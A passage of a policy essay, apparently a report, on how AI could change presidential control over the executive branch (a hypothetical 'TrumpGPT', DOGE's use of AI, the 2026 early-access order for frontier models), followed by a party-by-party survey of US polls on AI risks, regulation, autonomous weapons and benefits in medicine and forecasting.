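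Old legal doctrines would shield such an operation. Courts treat many military decisions as political questions that judges should not decide, and the state secrets privilege lets the government withhold evidence from a lawsuit. But the story is an odd example of presidential power, because the president can do almost as little as Congress to affect what happens. Machines that act before anyone can intervene would strengthen the executive branch against the other branches but weaken the president's control over it, so a president who cared about control might want slower machines.

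Deeks thinks outsiders can still exert some control, because American forces need allies and private suppliers, who may learn about secret systems and refuse to help. Patel doubts that technology companies will restrain the agencies that buy from them. She finds more hope in the secret court that supervises foreign intelligence surveillance, because Congress requires the government to review that court's important opinions for release. The public learned a good deal from the released opinions about programs that officials had long kept hidden.

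### One president and three million employees

Harry Truman predicted that Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, would find the presidency frustrating. Truman joked that Eisenhower would say "Do this! Do that!" and "nothing will happen". The federal government has nearly 3 million civilian employees in some 400 agencies, but a president can follow perhaps only 20 or 30 issues. Officials can delay or misread an order, and many never find out what the president wants.

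According to the unitary executive theory, this is a constitutional failing. Article II of the Constitution vests "the executive Power" in one president, so the theory's supporters conclude that the president must control everyone who exercises that power. Lawyers have fought mainly over the president's power to fire officials. In 1935, in *Humphrey's Executor*, the Supreme Court let Congress protect members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, from being fired without good cause. Dozens of agencies later gained similar protections.

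The theory was gaining ground at the Supreme Court when Rozenshtein spoke, and it has since won its biggest victory. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), decided on June 29, six justices overruled what remained of the 1935 precedent and allowed Trump to fire a Democratic FTC commissioner because her service did not fit his priorities. The ruling left open questions about lower-ranking officers and ordinary civil servants, which the Congressional Research Service lists in *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). On the same day, the Court ruled against Trump's dismissal of a governor of the Federal Reserve, the central bank. The Service attributes this to the bank's distinct history, while Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, emphasizes the narrower ground that the administration had not let the governor argue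 her case.

The power to fire people helps only if a president knows what they are doing. Rozenshtein argues that AI could solve this problem too. Software could read employees' emails and memos, and the Fourth Amendment would offer them little protection because they have few privacy rights in work communications. The White House could then train a model, which Rozenshtein calls "TrumpGPT", on the president's speeches, orders and posts. Agencies would send it every draft, and it would estimate what the president would think about a wetlands permit or a rule on organic labels, subjects he may never have considered. Staff would occasionally check a sample of its answers with him.

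Supporters of a strong presidency can make a good democratic argument for letting the president control executive officials. Voters elect the president, so if an unelected official who decides about wetlands ignores the president's policy, the election has changed less than voters had reason to expect. Putting one president in charge also makes it clear whom to blame. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority in *Slaughter*, relied on Alexander Hamilton's warning that dividing executive power among several people "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility".

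The Daily Journal's *The unitary executive needs a legislative counterweight* accepts part of this argument. Voters have more influence over a president than over an independent commissioner, even though they judge presidents on their overall record rather than on single decisions and a second-term president never faces them again. But independent agencies also write rules, and according to the article, putting them under the president removes a check on concentrated power.

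TrumpGPT would also weaken Roberts's argument for presidential control, which is that it makes one person answerable. If a model denies a permit based on its prediction of what the president wants, the president can take credit when the decision is popular and blame the software when it isn't. The unelected people who choose the training data would also have a lot of influence.

The law poses some obstacles. The Administrative Procedure Act requires agencies to give reasons for their rules, and courts can strike down arbitrary ones. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's power to impose such general procedures. A judge would be unlikely to accept a model's prediction as the only reason for a wetlands rule. But an agency could take its conclusion from the model and have another AI write a plausible justification, so this protection is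 weaker than it looks. Rozenshtein would rather keep some bureaucratic friction. He asks supporters of the unitary executive to consider whether the professional independence and expert dissent they see as dysfunction help prevent tyranny.

### What agencies have automated

The government has adopted AI quickly since 2025, although nothing on the public record resembles TrumpGPT. In April 2025 the White House budget office told every agency to speed up its use of AI. A year later the official inventory listed 3,611 uses, of which 1,818 were in operation or being tested, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*. These totals are a poor measure of AI's effect on presidential power, because a tool that summarizes documents counts as much as one that selects people for investigation, and the inventory rules exclude national security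 systems.

The closest precedent came from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting office that Elon Musk unofficially led. In early 2025 the administration emailed federal employees an offer to resign and, Rozenshtein says, DOGE sorted the replies with Llama 2, a model from Meta. Anyone can download Llama 2, so Meta had no way to refuse DOGE the use of it. After a later email asked employees to list their week's accomplishments, DOGE used AI to judge whether their work was essential. Rozenshtein infers that the same technology could be used to look for dissent or disloyalty. He is surely right, but he offers no evidence that DOGE tried this.

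DOGE also built an "AI Deregulation Decision Tool" to eliminate about half of nearly 200,000 federal rules. Schneier on Security reported in September 2025 that DOGE had few automation successes and had saved little. Schneier and Sanders blame the aims of the people in charge more than the technology. They would like AI to translate public services and help review applications for disability benefits, since by their account some 30,000 Americans die each year while waiting for a decision. Rozenshtein also wants the government to use AI to provide faster service. These uses require some of the same databases and software that a president could misuse.

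Merging the databases has met more legal resistance. In March 2025 Trump ordered agencies to give officials he designates full access to unclassified records across the government, saying this would help find waste and fraud. In April the Treasury agreed to share taxpayers' addresses with immigration authorities, but a federal judge halted the sharing that November. Congress had restricted the use of tax records after Watergate, partly because Nixon had tried to use the IRS against his political opponents. Rozenshtein's immigration system would need this kind of combined data, so privacy statutes may restrain presidents more than the constitutional doctrines he discusses.

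### Early access to frontier models

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that directs agencies to design a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to some frontier AI models. The order is more modest than news reports suggested. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and codebreaking, uses a classified test to decide which models have advanced hacking abilities. Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", whom they choose together with the government. The order states that it may not be read as authorizing compulsory licensing.

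The security argument is strong. In April Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model that was very good at hacking, and hospitals and utilities need time to fix weaknesses before criminals get similar tools. In *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (International Center for Law & Economics, 2026), Kristian Stout welcomed the voluntary approach but warned that it could give future administrations too much leverage over developers.

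The program's voluntary status came into doubt less than two weeks later, on June 12, when the Commerce Department put export controls on Mythos and on Fable, Anthropic's public model, and both went offline. Later that month OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and in July the administration approved a broad release. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, concluded that the program was voluntary "in name only". *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, also called it de facto licensing.

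The government already had some of the access it wanted. The federal cyberdefense agency received a preview of Mythos in June, before the White House had set clear rules for using it, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*. In *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported that by August the NSA wanted access to every model and that its deputy director would not name the companies taking part. The White House finished the framework in August but had not published it by October 13, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

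A month's head start is probably not enough to make a president unaccountable. The greater danger is that it has no clear end. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order never defines a trusted partner or limits how long partners may have a model before the public does. The government and a developer could therefore keep a model to themselves indefinitely, which would come close to the exclusive access that Forethought fears. The Center for American Progress gives the example of an administration secretly letting the Republican National Committee use a new model before an election and denying it to the Democratic National Committee. A Democratic president could do the reverse. Nobody has shown that any of this has happened, and the Center grants that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

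The order invokes no statute, and Just Security's essay argues that courts would quickly block a compulsory permit system that no statute authorized. But the courts can protect a company only if it sues, and a developer that depends on the government for contracts and export permission may prefer to agree to its requests.

### An office that both parties enlarged

The historian Arthur Schlesinger Jr., a former Kennedy White House aide, published *The Imperial Presidency* in 1973, while Nixon was in office. Rozenshtein observes that every administration since then, of either party, has argued for broad executive power. *The Making of Presidential Administration* (2024), a *Harvard Law Review* article, describes the present as an era of "presidential primacy" that followed a recent transformation of the constitutional system. Barack Obama and Donald Trump each decided how much of a statute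 would take effect. Obama used enforcement discretion to spare hundreds of thousands of young immigrants from deportation, and Republicans accused him of neglecting his duty to execute the law. Trump's critics now accuse him of executing it too zealously.

Whichever party holds the presidency has little reason to limit the president's power. A president can also veto such limits, and Rozenshtein doubts that Congress could override the veto. AI policy has already followed this pattern. Biden's order on safety tests relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute. Trump revoked the order as a burden on innovation, but less than eighteen months later, OpenAI was waiting for his administration to approve the release of its newest model.

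## Surveys of AI harms: where voters of both parties agree

Most voters in both parties think AI is developing too fast and want the government to do more to control it. AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research organization at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults on September 24–28, 2026. It found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Among all adults, 64% said "too fast", about a quarter said the pace was about right, and 8% said it was too slow. About eight in ten adults, with similar shares in both parties, thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

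People may mean different things by "human control". Ortutay and Sanders (2026) interviewed a Minnesota truck driver for *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. He brought up the killer robots of *Terminator*, but his main worry was that self-driving trucks would take his job. Republicans and Democrats also gave similar answers on protecting workers. They differed on other aims, with Republicans caring more about economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats more about the environment.

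AP-NORC uses a probability sample, meaning it picks people at random, so nearly every adult has some chance of taking part. Many cheaper polls rely on volunteers who sign up to take surveys online. Pollsters can weight these samples to match the population by age, race and party, but volunteers may still differ from other people in ways that weighting can't correct.

### Majorities and gaps

The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania also uses a probability sample. Between February 17 and March 20, 2026, it asked 1,330 adult citizens whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. In the center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026), 65% said too little (77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans), and only 8% said too much. Even among the few people who expected AI to be very good for the country, 43%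 wanted more regulation.

The center repeated the question in June and July, mostly with the same people. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans now said too little. 74% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans expected AI to harm privacy and data security over the next ten years, and 66% and 57% expected it to make children less safe online. The party gap was 9 percentage points on each of these harms but 22 on regulation. Differences between samples can't explain the wider gap on regulation, since the same people answered all three questions.

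Some harms divide the parties much more. The gap was 16 points on jobs and 21 points on the environment, where 58% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans expected damage. Democrats and Republicans had long disagreed about environmental protection, and many probably applied those views to AI.

Gaps between the parties are less precise than they look because each party makes up only part of a sample. For a share *p* of *n* people, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(*d* × *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *d* is the design effect, which allows for the precision lost through weighting. Annenberg's summer survey had 643 Democrats, 515 Republicans and a design effect of 1.67. The margin is about 4 points for the Democrats' 80% and 5.5 points for the Republicans' 58%. The two errors combine to √(4.0² + 5.5²), or about 7 points, so the real gap could be from 15 to 29 points. The drop in the gap since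 the spring, from 24 points to 22, is too small to distinguish from sampling error.

The spring figure of 53% for Republicans may also not have been a majority, because the margin of error was 5.6 points and the true share could have been 48%. The summer figure of 58% is more reliable evidence of a majority, and two later polls support it. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of registered voters that ended on October 5, 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans wanted stricter regulation, according to International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026). Later that month, *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the progressive polling project Navigator Research, reported shares of 74% and 61%.

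Results for independents are even less reliable. Annenberg first reported that 72% of them said "too little" in the spring survey, but its later tables give 61% for the same survey. The group in the later tables had only 162 people and included those who named no party, which may explain the difference.

A small gap between the parties doesn't always mean that majorities of both agree. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked a probability sample of 5,023 adults how they felt about the growing use of AI in daily life. Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, reported that 51% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans were more concerned than excited, and half of Republicans is not a majority. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, similarly found that about 49% of Democrats and 47%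 of Republicans considered AI very or extremely risky for society, based on an online survey of 2,519 adults in October 2025. Adding those who chose "somewhat risky" raises both figures to around 85%, so whether majorities of both parties agree depends on whether that answer is counted.

### A treaty against autonomous weapons

The most detailed survey on armed machines comes from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, which questioned 1,202 adults from July 30 to August 7, 2025. Unlike most pollsters, it gave people a briefing and the main arguments on each side before asking for their opinions. Experts from both sides of the debate had reviewed this material.

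The briefing in the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explained that armies might want lethal autonomous weapons because they could send out thousands with fewer human controllers, but that the weapons might hit civilians. Under the proposed treaty, AI could still find and lock onto targets, but a human would have to decide whether to fire. A United Nations agency would inspect members' weapons, and countries that stayed out would come under pressure to adopt the ban too.

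Respondents then rated four arguments. These are the shares who found each one very or somewhat convincing:

| Argument | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| For: weapons that operate on their own are too risky, and a swarm of drones could kill thousands in a city | 81% | 83% | 81% |
| Against: AI will be more accurate than soldiers and keep them safer, and countries outside the treaty would gain an advantage | 60% | 58% | 65% |
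| Against: existing treaties already prohibit weapons that can't tell civilians from soldiers | 64% | 62% | 68% |
| For: nobody can know how the weapons will behave until they are in a real war, so a ban is the cautious choice | 74% | 75% | 78% |

Finally, 74% favored having the United States work toward the treaty, including 77% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans. Support was 71% in very Republican states and 76% in very Democratic ones. On a scale from 0 to 10, two-thirds of respondents rated the proposal 6 or higher, and another 18% rated it 5, which the researchers labeled "just tolerable".

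This result is good evidence that voters in both parties would accept a ban even after hearing reasons against it. They were also willing to let foreign inspectors examine American weapons. However, the question combined the ban with the inspections, so some people may have supported both because they liked one.

Many respondents were also easy to persuade. Since 81% found the first argument for the treaty convincing and 64% found the second argument against it convincing, at least 45% accepted both. Some of them may have been weighing a hard question fairly, but others may have been agreeing with whatever they had just read. The order of the arguments could also have helped the treaty, because respondents read arguments for it first and last, but it was probably not decisive. In the same survey, 79% backed government tests of AI before it makes important decisions about people, even though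 the last argument they read was against the tests.

The survey's main weakness is its sample, which came from online panels of volunteers; 7.9% of those invited took part. Republicans in the sample were slightly more likely than Democrats to support government testing (84% to 81%). This is hard to reconcile with Annenberg's finding that Republicans were far less likely to want more regulation. The briefings may have changed Republicans' minds, or these volunteers may be unusually willing to approve of proposals.

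The questionnaire also left out where Trump or either party stood on the treaty. The American government opposes such a ban, as the Program for Public Consultation notes in *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In a real campaign for the treaty, Republicans would quickly learn that their president opposed it. Overall support had already fallen from 81% in March 2024 to 74%. If each survey has a margin of error of 3 points, chance alone would rarely produce a 7-point drop, so some people probably changed their minds.

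### Human judgment and military targets

In March 2026 the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 2,200 adults for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Of those surveyed, 75% agreed that decisions about lethal force in war should involve "meaningful human judgment" instead of being left entirely to AI (Rocco, 2026, *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons*).

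The announcement gives no results by party, but the overall figure of 75% limits how far apart the parties could be. Suppose Republicans and people who lean Republican make up 45% of adults. If 90% of everyone else agreed with the statement, they would account for 49.5 of the 75 percentage points. Republicans would account for the other 25.5, so about 57% of this group would have agreed. A majority of Republicans therefore very likely agreed, but the gap between the parties could be anything from zero to more than 30 points.

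It is also hard to tell what people were agreeing to. Few people would say they want war left entirely to machines, and because the Pentagon's directive already calls for human judgment, someone happy with current policy could agree with the statement as easily as someone who wants a ban.

Answers are less lopsided when the questions are more concrete. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll called 1,397 adults at random for *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and found that 51% opposed the military using AI to select targets, while 36% supported it. Opposition reached 69% in Generation Z, the youngest adults, while the oldest generation narrowly supported it. Opposition may be growing. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 57% of registered voters opposed letting the government use AI to decide on military targets, up from 49% in August 2025, according to a Taiwanese news report,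 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026). In a March YouGov (2026) poll, more people also supported than opposed limits on the military's use of AI tools.

Polls by advocacy groups deserve extra scrutiny, even when the interviewing is sound, because the groups choose which questions to ask and which answers to publicize. Americans for Responsible Innovation, for example, campaigns for the human oversight that its poll asked about. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, which also favors AI safeguards, called party differences "negligible", but Annenberg found a 22-point gap on regulation that same summer. The institute had voters choose between mandatory safety standards, no regulation and a ban. Standards look moderate beside the other two, and people tend to pick the middle option. Sponsorship doesn't always change the results. Navigator Research also has a political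 side, but its figure for Republicans on regulation matched the one from Reuters/Ipsos.

### Surveillance and a president with AI

Pollsters have asked far less about Fisher's other great fear, a president who can seize unlimited power. They appear to have asked very little about whether Republicans and Democrats worry about a president's use of AI, or about AI concentrating power in the government or a few companies. The closest questions are about surveillance, motives and trust.

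In the Morning Consult poll, 76% were concerned that AI could enable "unprecedented government surveillance of American citizens". But when Quinnipiac asked that same month about the military using AI in surveillance "for security purposes", 45% were in favor and 44% against. Someone could reasonably support surveillance of terrorists and still worry that the government will watch everyone else. But the wording also matters a lot, because the first question suggests an abuse and the second suggests a good reason for surveillance. An actual surveillance program would have both a security purpose and a potential for abuse, and neither poll shows how people would weigh them.

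Americans seem to worry more about people using AI than about AI acting on its own. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from September, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents. Those humans could be scammers, terrorists or foreign governments as easily as an American president. In the same poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. When CBS News asked why these companies encourage people to use AI, large majorities thought the companies wanted more power for themselves. The CBS question is the closest to a poll on concentration of power, but people can suspect executives of wanting power without thinking that nobody could stop them.

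Views of the government depend more on party. In March 2025, two months into Trump's second term, Pew asked 3,605 adults whether they trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. In Anderson and Bishop's analysis, 54% of Republicans did, compared with 36% of Democrats. More Democrats, 54%, trusted the European Union to do so. The most likely explanation is that many people were thinking of Trump, although Pew's question didn't mention him.

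If Republicans trust the government with AI under a Republican president and Democrats trust it under a Democratic one, that would be a problem for Fisher's claim, because each party would fear the other side's president rather than presidential power itself. Party loyalty has limits, since a third of Republicans in the October Reuters/Ipsos poll thought the Trump administration wasn't taking the risks of AI seriously enough. A better test would ask some people about AI under a president from their own party and others about AI under a president they had voted against. If both groups were equally worried, the fear would be bipartisan in the way Fisher means.

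### Who should handle AI

Neither party has won the public's trust on AI. In the September AP-NORC poll, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more to handle it, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their own side would do better. Thirty-one percent of adults approved of Trump's handling of AI.

Voters look more partisan when pollsters don't offer them the option of choosing neither party. In an April poll by Fox News (2026), 51% of registered voters said the Democrats would handle AI better and 46% said the Republicans would, a difference within the margin of error. Among Republicans, 84% chose their own party. Only about 3% of all voters chose neither party, although many people in AP-NORC's poll trusted neither.

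Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democrat who lost to Trump in 2024, would have done a better or worse job than he had on eight issues. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said better. This 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, compared with 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy. AI regulation also had the largest share of people who expected no difference between the two, including 22% of each party. Voters were therefore less partisan about AI than about the other issues, but naming two politicians still produced a far wider gap than any question about harm.

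The public is also unsure which level of government should lead AI regulation. In Annenberg's spring survey, 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead, 15% wanted the states to and 33% didn't know. In each party, 15% chose the states. Fewer Republicans than Democrats chose the federal government (47% to 57%), mainly because more Republicans were undecided. People can want the federal government to lead without wanting it to override state laws, as Trump plans to do. Preemption of state laws was the least popular proposal that the AI Policy Institute tested.

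A Balara (2025) report on a December Fox News poll described voters as divided over who should regulate AI, even though eight in ten wanted companies to develop it carefully. Navigator let people choose up to three bodies they would trust to regulate it. 48% chose independent experts, 33% a new federal agency like the Food and Drug Administration, 21% AI companies, and 21% an international organization, while 17% trusted none of the options. Experts may be popular partly because the option doesn't specify who would appoint them, which the parties would disagree about.

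### Drifting apart over how serious the risks are

Not every later poll has matched the near tie Pew found in June 2025. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI "very serious" in September 2026. That 24-point gap is far too large to be explained by sampling error. Independents were in between at 45%.

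The two questions are different, however. Pew asked whether people were more concerned than excited, so someone with mild worries and no enthusiasm would count as concerned. YouGov's figure covers only those who chose the strongest answer. In Quinnipiac's March poll, most Republicans were concerned about AI, but less strongly than Democrats, so the gap between the parties depends on which answers are counted. Among Democrats, 49% were "very concerned," compared with 28% of Republicans, a gap of 21 points. Adding those who were "somewhat concerned" brings the figures to 89% and 78%, a gap of 11 points.

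Pew's earlier surveys also suggest that the tie was temporary. The share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in 2025. Among Republicans, it fell from about 59% in 2023 to 50% in 2025. The two trends crossed in 2025, and if they continued, Democrats would now be clearly more worried. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reported that about half of all adults were still more concerned than excited in 2026, but the total could have stayed stable while the parties moved in opposite directions.

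The clearest sign of a split is in concern about AI causing the end of humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that between 2023 and 2026, the share who were concerned rose from 42% to 61% among liberals and went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. Trump's attacks on talk of existential risk don't seem to have made conservatives less worried. Liberals may be responding to more capable AI, or to seeing it develop under a president they distrust.

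Other evidence is mixed on whether the partisan gap is growing. In a May poll by YouGov (2026), 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans said AI was moving too fast, a gap of 9 points. In September, the gap on a similar AP-NORC question was 22 points. Republicans may have become less worried over the summer, but YouGov uses a panel of volunteers and AP-NORC doesn't, so the difference in method could also explain the wider gap. Annenberg asked mostly the same people the same questions in the winter and in July, and the gap on regulation did not grow.

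Here are the main results by party, in order of date. Pew, Annenberg, AP-NORC and Quinnipiac used probability samples.

| Survey and dates | Sample | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, in Anderson and Bishop, Mar. 24–30, 2025 | 3,605 adults | Trust the US to regulate AI effectively | 36% | 54% | 18 |
| Pew, in Anderson and Bishop, June 9–15, 2025 | 5,023 adults | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 50% | 1 |
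| Program for Public Consultation, July 30–Aug. 7, 2025 | 1,202 adults, online volunteers | Favor a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons | 77% | 75% | 2 |
| Eom and colleagues, Oct. 7–16, 2025 | 2,519 adults, online | AI is very or extremely risky for society | 49% | 47% | 2 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, Feb. 17–Mar. 20, 2026 | 1,330 adult citizens | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 53% | 24 |
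| Quinnipiac University Poll, Mar. 19–23, 2026 | 1,397 adults | Very concerned about AI | 49% | 28% | 21 |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, same poll | 1,397 adults | Very or somewhat concerned about AI | 89% | 78% | 11 |
| YouGov, May 9–11, 2026 | Adults, online volunteers | AI is moving too fast | 77% | 68% | 9 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June 16–July 19, 2026 | 1,320 adults | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% | 22 |
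| Annenberg Public Policy Center, same survey | 1,320 adults | AI will harm privacy and data security | 74% | 65% | 9 |
| YouGov, Sept. 18–21, 2026 | Online volunteers | Risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| AP-NORC, in Labow, Sept. 24–28, 2026 | 2,140 adults | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| Reuters/Ipsos, in International Business Times, Sept. 30–Oct. 5, 2026 | Registered voters | Want stricter regulation of AI | 80% | 61% | 19 |
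| Navigator Research, Oct. 2026 | National sample | Want more regulation of AI | 74% | 61% | 13 |

The gaps between the parties are mostly wider in 2026 than in 2025, but few of the questions are the same. Republican support for regulation was between 58% and 61% in the three most recent polls on the subject, with no sign of collapse. Republicans and Democrats have diverged more in how alarmed they are than in whether they want the government to act. That could matter in Congress, because legislators have more to fear from a few angry voters than from many who mildly favor something.

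### A worry that rarely decides votes

In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) described a survey of 3,008 registered voters conducted from May 29 to June 3. Of these, 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction was likely, or a quarter of all respondents, left AI off their list.

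Some people who say in surveys that AI will likely end humanity probably don't believe it very firmly, since their answer doesn't commit them to anything. Others may be sincere but think that politicians can't do anything about it, or feel that problems such as paying the rent are more urgent. Pollsters can also make worry look more widespread by suggesting things to worry about. When Navigator gave people a list of possible AI problems, from cyberattacks to energy costs, most were concerned about every item.

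AI is becoming more important to voters, however. Navigator asks people to choose the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. AI was on 7% of lists in December 2025, 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October, when it was level with crime and taxes but still far behind the cost of living at 61%. A Republican legislator who votes against AI rules that most Republican voters want will probably lose few of those voters over it, but the risk of losing them grew between December and October.

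## Surveys and results on the benefits: medicine, science and energy

Fisher writes that everybody wants cures and nearly free energy, but Americans are much more likely to expect AI to help with medicine than with energy bills. In early 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed Americans on how AI would affect seven areas of life. A majority, 57%, expected it to help medical research, while 19% expected it to help the economy and 14% expected it to help with household utility costs. Only relations with China ranked lower, at 5%.

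### Hopes by party

Other surveys show confidence in AI as a tool for scientists. Gallup found in 2025 that 61% of Americans thought AI would improve the country's scientific research (Vigers and Lall, *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*). In a Pew survey that year, 74% wanted AI to play a role in weather forecasting (Axios, *Most Americans don't want AI doing everything*, 2025).

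An overall figure of 61% is too low to guarantee a majority in each party. The available results by party suggest that Republicans are modestly more optimistic. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) reported that 84% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats considered AI at least somewhat beneficial for society. About 85% of each party also considered it at least somewhat risky, so most Republicans and most Democrats must have considered it both beneficial and risky. YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump* also found Republicans more likely to expect good effects on society.

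Similar shares of Republicans and Democrats told AP-NORC in September 2026 that promoting innovation should be a high priority for the government, as Labow reported. But "innovation" is vague, so one respondent may have been thinking of cancer research and another of freeing companies from regulation.

Hopes also seem to have faded since 2025. Gallup (2026) reported that the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% to 39% in a year. Another 52% thought it did equal amounts of each, so at most 9% thought it did more good. In September, however, YouGov still found that many Americans expected big benefits. People can expect big benefits from AI in one field and still dislike its overall effect.

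### A new drug and a new prescriber

Americans are more hopeful about AI in the laboratory than in the doctor's office. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) describes a Pew survey of 3,488 adults in June. If AI is used for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, 37% expected patients' health to improve, 36% expected it to worsen and 26% expected little difference. Sixty percent would be uncomfortable if AI did such things in their own care. Acceptance varied by task. As a translator, AI was acceptable to 78%, usually with a human checking its work, but only 5% would let it decide insurance claims alone.

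People have a sensible reason to trust AI more with research than with diagnosis. A drug that AI helped design must still pass trials before doctors can prescribe it, but a wrong diagnosis can hurt a patient straight away.

One such drug is rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, which used AI both to choose the protein the drug blocks and to design the molecule. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. Xu, Ren and colleagues published a trial of it in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. They randomly assigned 71 patients in China to a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks, and neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking what. The trial mainly tested safety, and side effects were about as common on the drug as on the placebo. The amount of air patients could forcibly breathe out rose by an average of 98 milliliters on the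 highest dose and fell by 20 on the placebo.

That is promising for a disease in which lung function normally declines, but each group had fewer than 20 patients. The groups' 95% margins of error were about 88 and 96 milliliters, which gives a margin of √(88² + 96²), or about 130 milliliters, for the difference between them. The drug's true advantage could therefore be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 250 milliliters. Showing that the drug keeps people alive would require a longer trial with several hundred patients.

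The public wants human review of medical AI, and Utah is testing how far that review can be reduced. On October 5, 2026, the state began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of skin treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For patients 101 to 500, a physician reviews each decision after the AI has made it, and from then on physicians check only a weekly sample. Most people in Pew's survey would probably recognize the first stage as human review, but not the last. Acne creams are a cautious place to begin, and good results with them would be weak evidence about riskier drugs.

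### Hurricanes and the public money behind them

Weather forecasting has the clearest results, because a forecaster learns within days whether a prediction was right. The National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025. AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reported that Google DeepMind's model makes three-day forecasts about as good as earlier models' two-day ones. An extra day matters a great deal to a city that has to evacuate. Meteorologist Michael Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* compared the model with the center's official forecasts for the 2026 season through September 6. Google DeepMind's model predicted storms' paths better, by up to 30% at five days, and their strength about as well. One season is a small sample, but the improvement is consistent with the longer record.

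DeepMind is a private company, but its model learned from decades of weather records that public agencies collected. Republicans and Democrats agree on the benefit but disagree about how much to spend on public research. For 2026, the Trump administration proposed closing the research office of the federal weather and ocean agency, cutting the National Science Foundation by more than half and cutting the National Institutes of Health by about 40%. It argued that science agencies had paid for wasteful or ideological projects and that universities spent too much of their grants on overhead. Democrats answered that the cuts would stop research that leads to future cures. Congress, with Republicans in control of both chambers, kept most of the funding.

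Both parties have been more willing to support AI research itself. In 2020 Congress included the National AI Initiative Act in a defense bill. The act set up research institutes and a plan to share computing power with academics. Trump vetoed the defense bill over other matters, and large majorities of both parties overrode him. The Biden administration began a pilot of the sharing plan in January 2024, and Trump's AI plan of July 2025 endorsed it. That November Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which directs the Department of Energy to combine the national laboratories' data and supercomputers to train AI for science, including work on fusion. Biden's Energy Department had proposed a similar program.

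Competition with China helps keep this coalition together. *Both Parties Agree on AI, Just Not Why* (2026), by the consultancy Penta Group, cites the Future of AI Innovation Act, whose sponsors include two Democratic and two Republican senators who want to stay ahead of China. Voters are less united on that aim, which Republicans rank higher than Democrats do.

### Energy from AI and energy for AI

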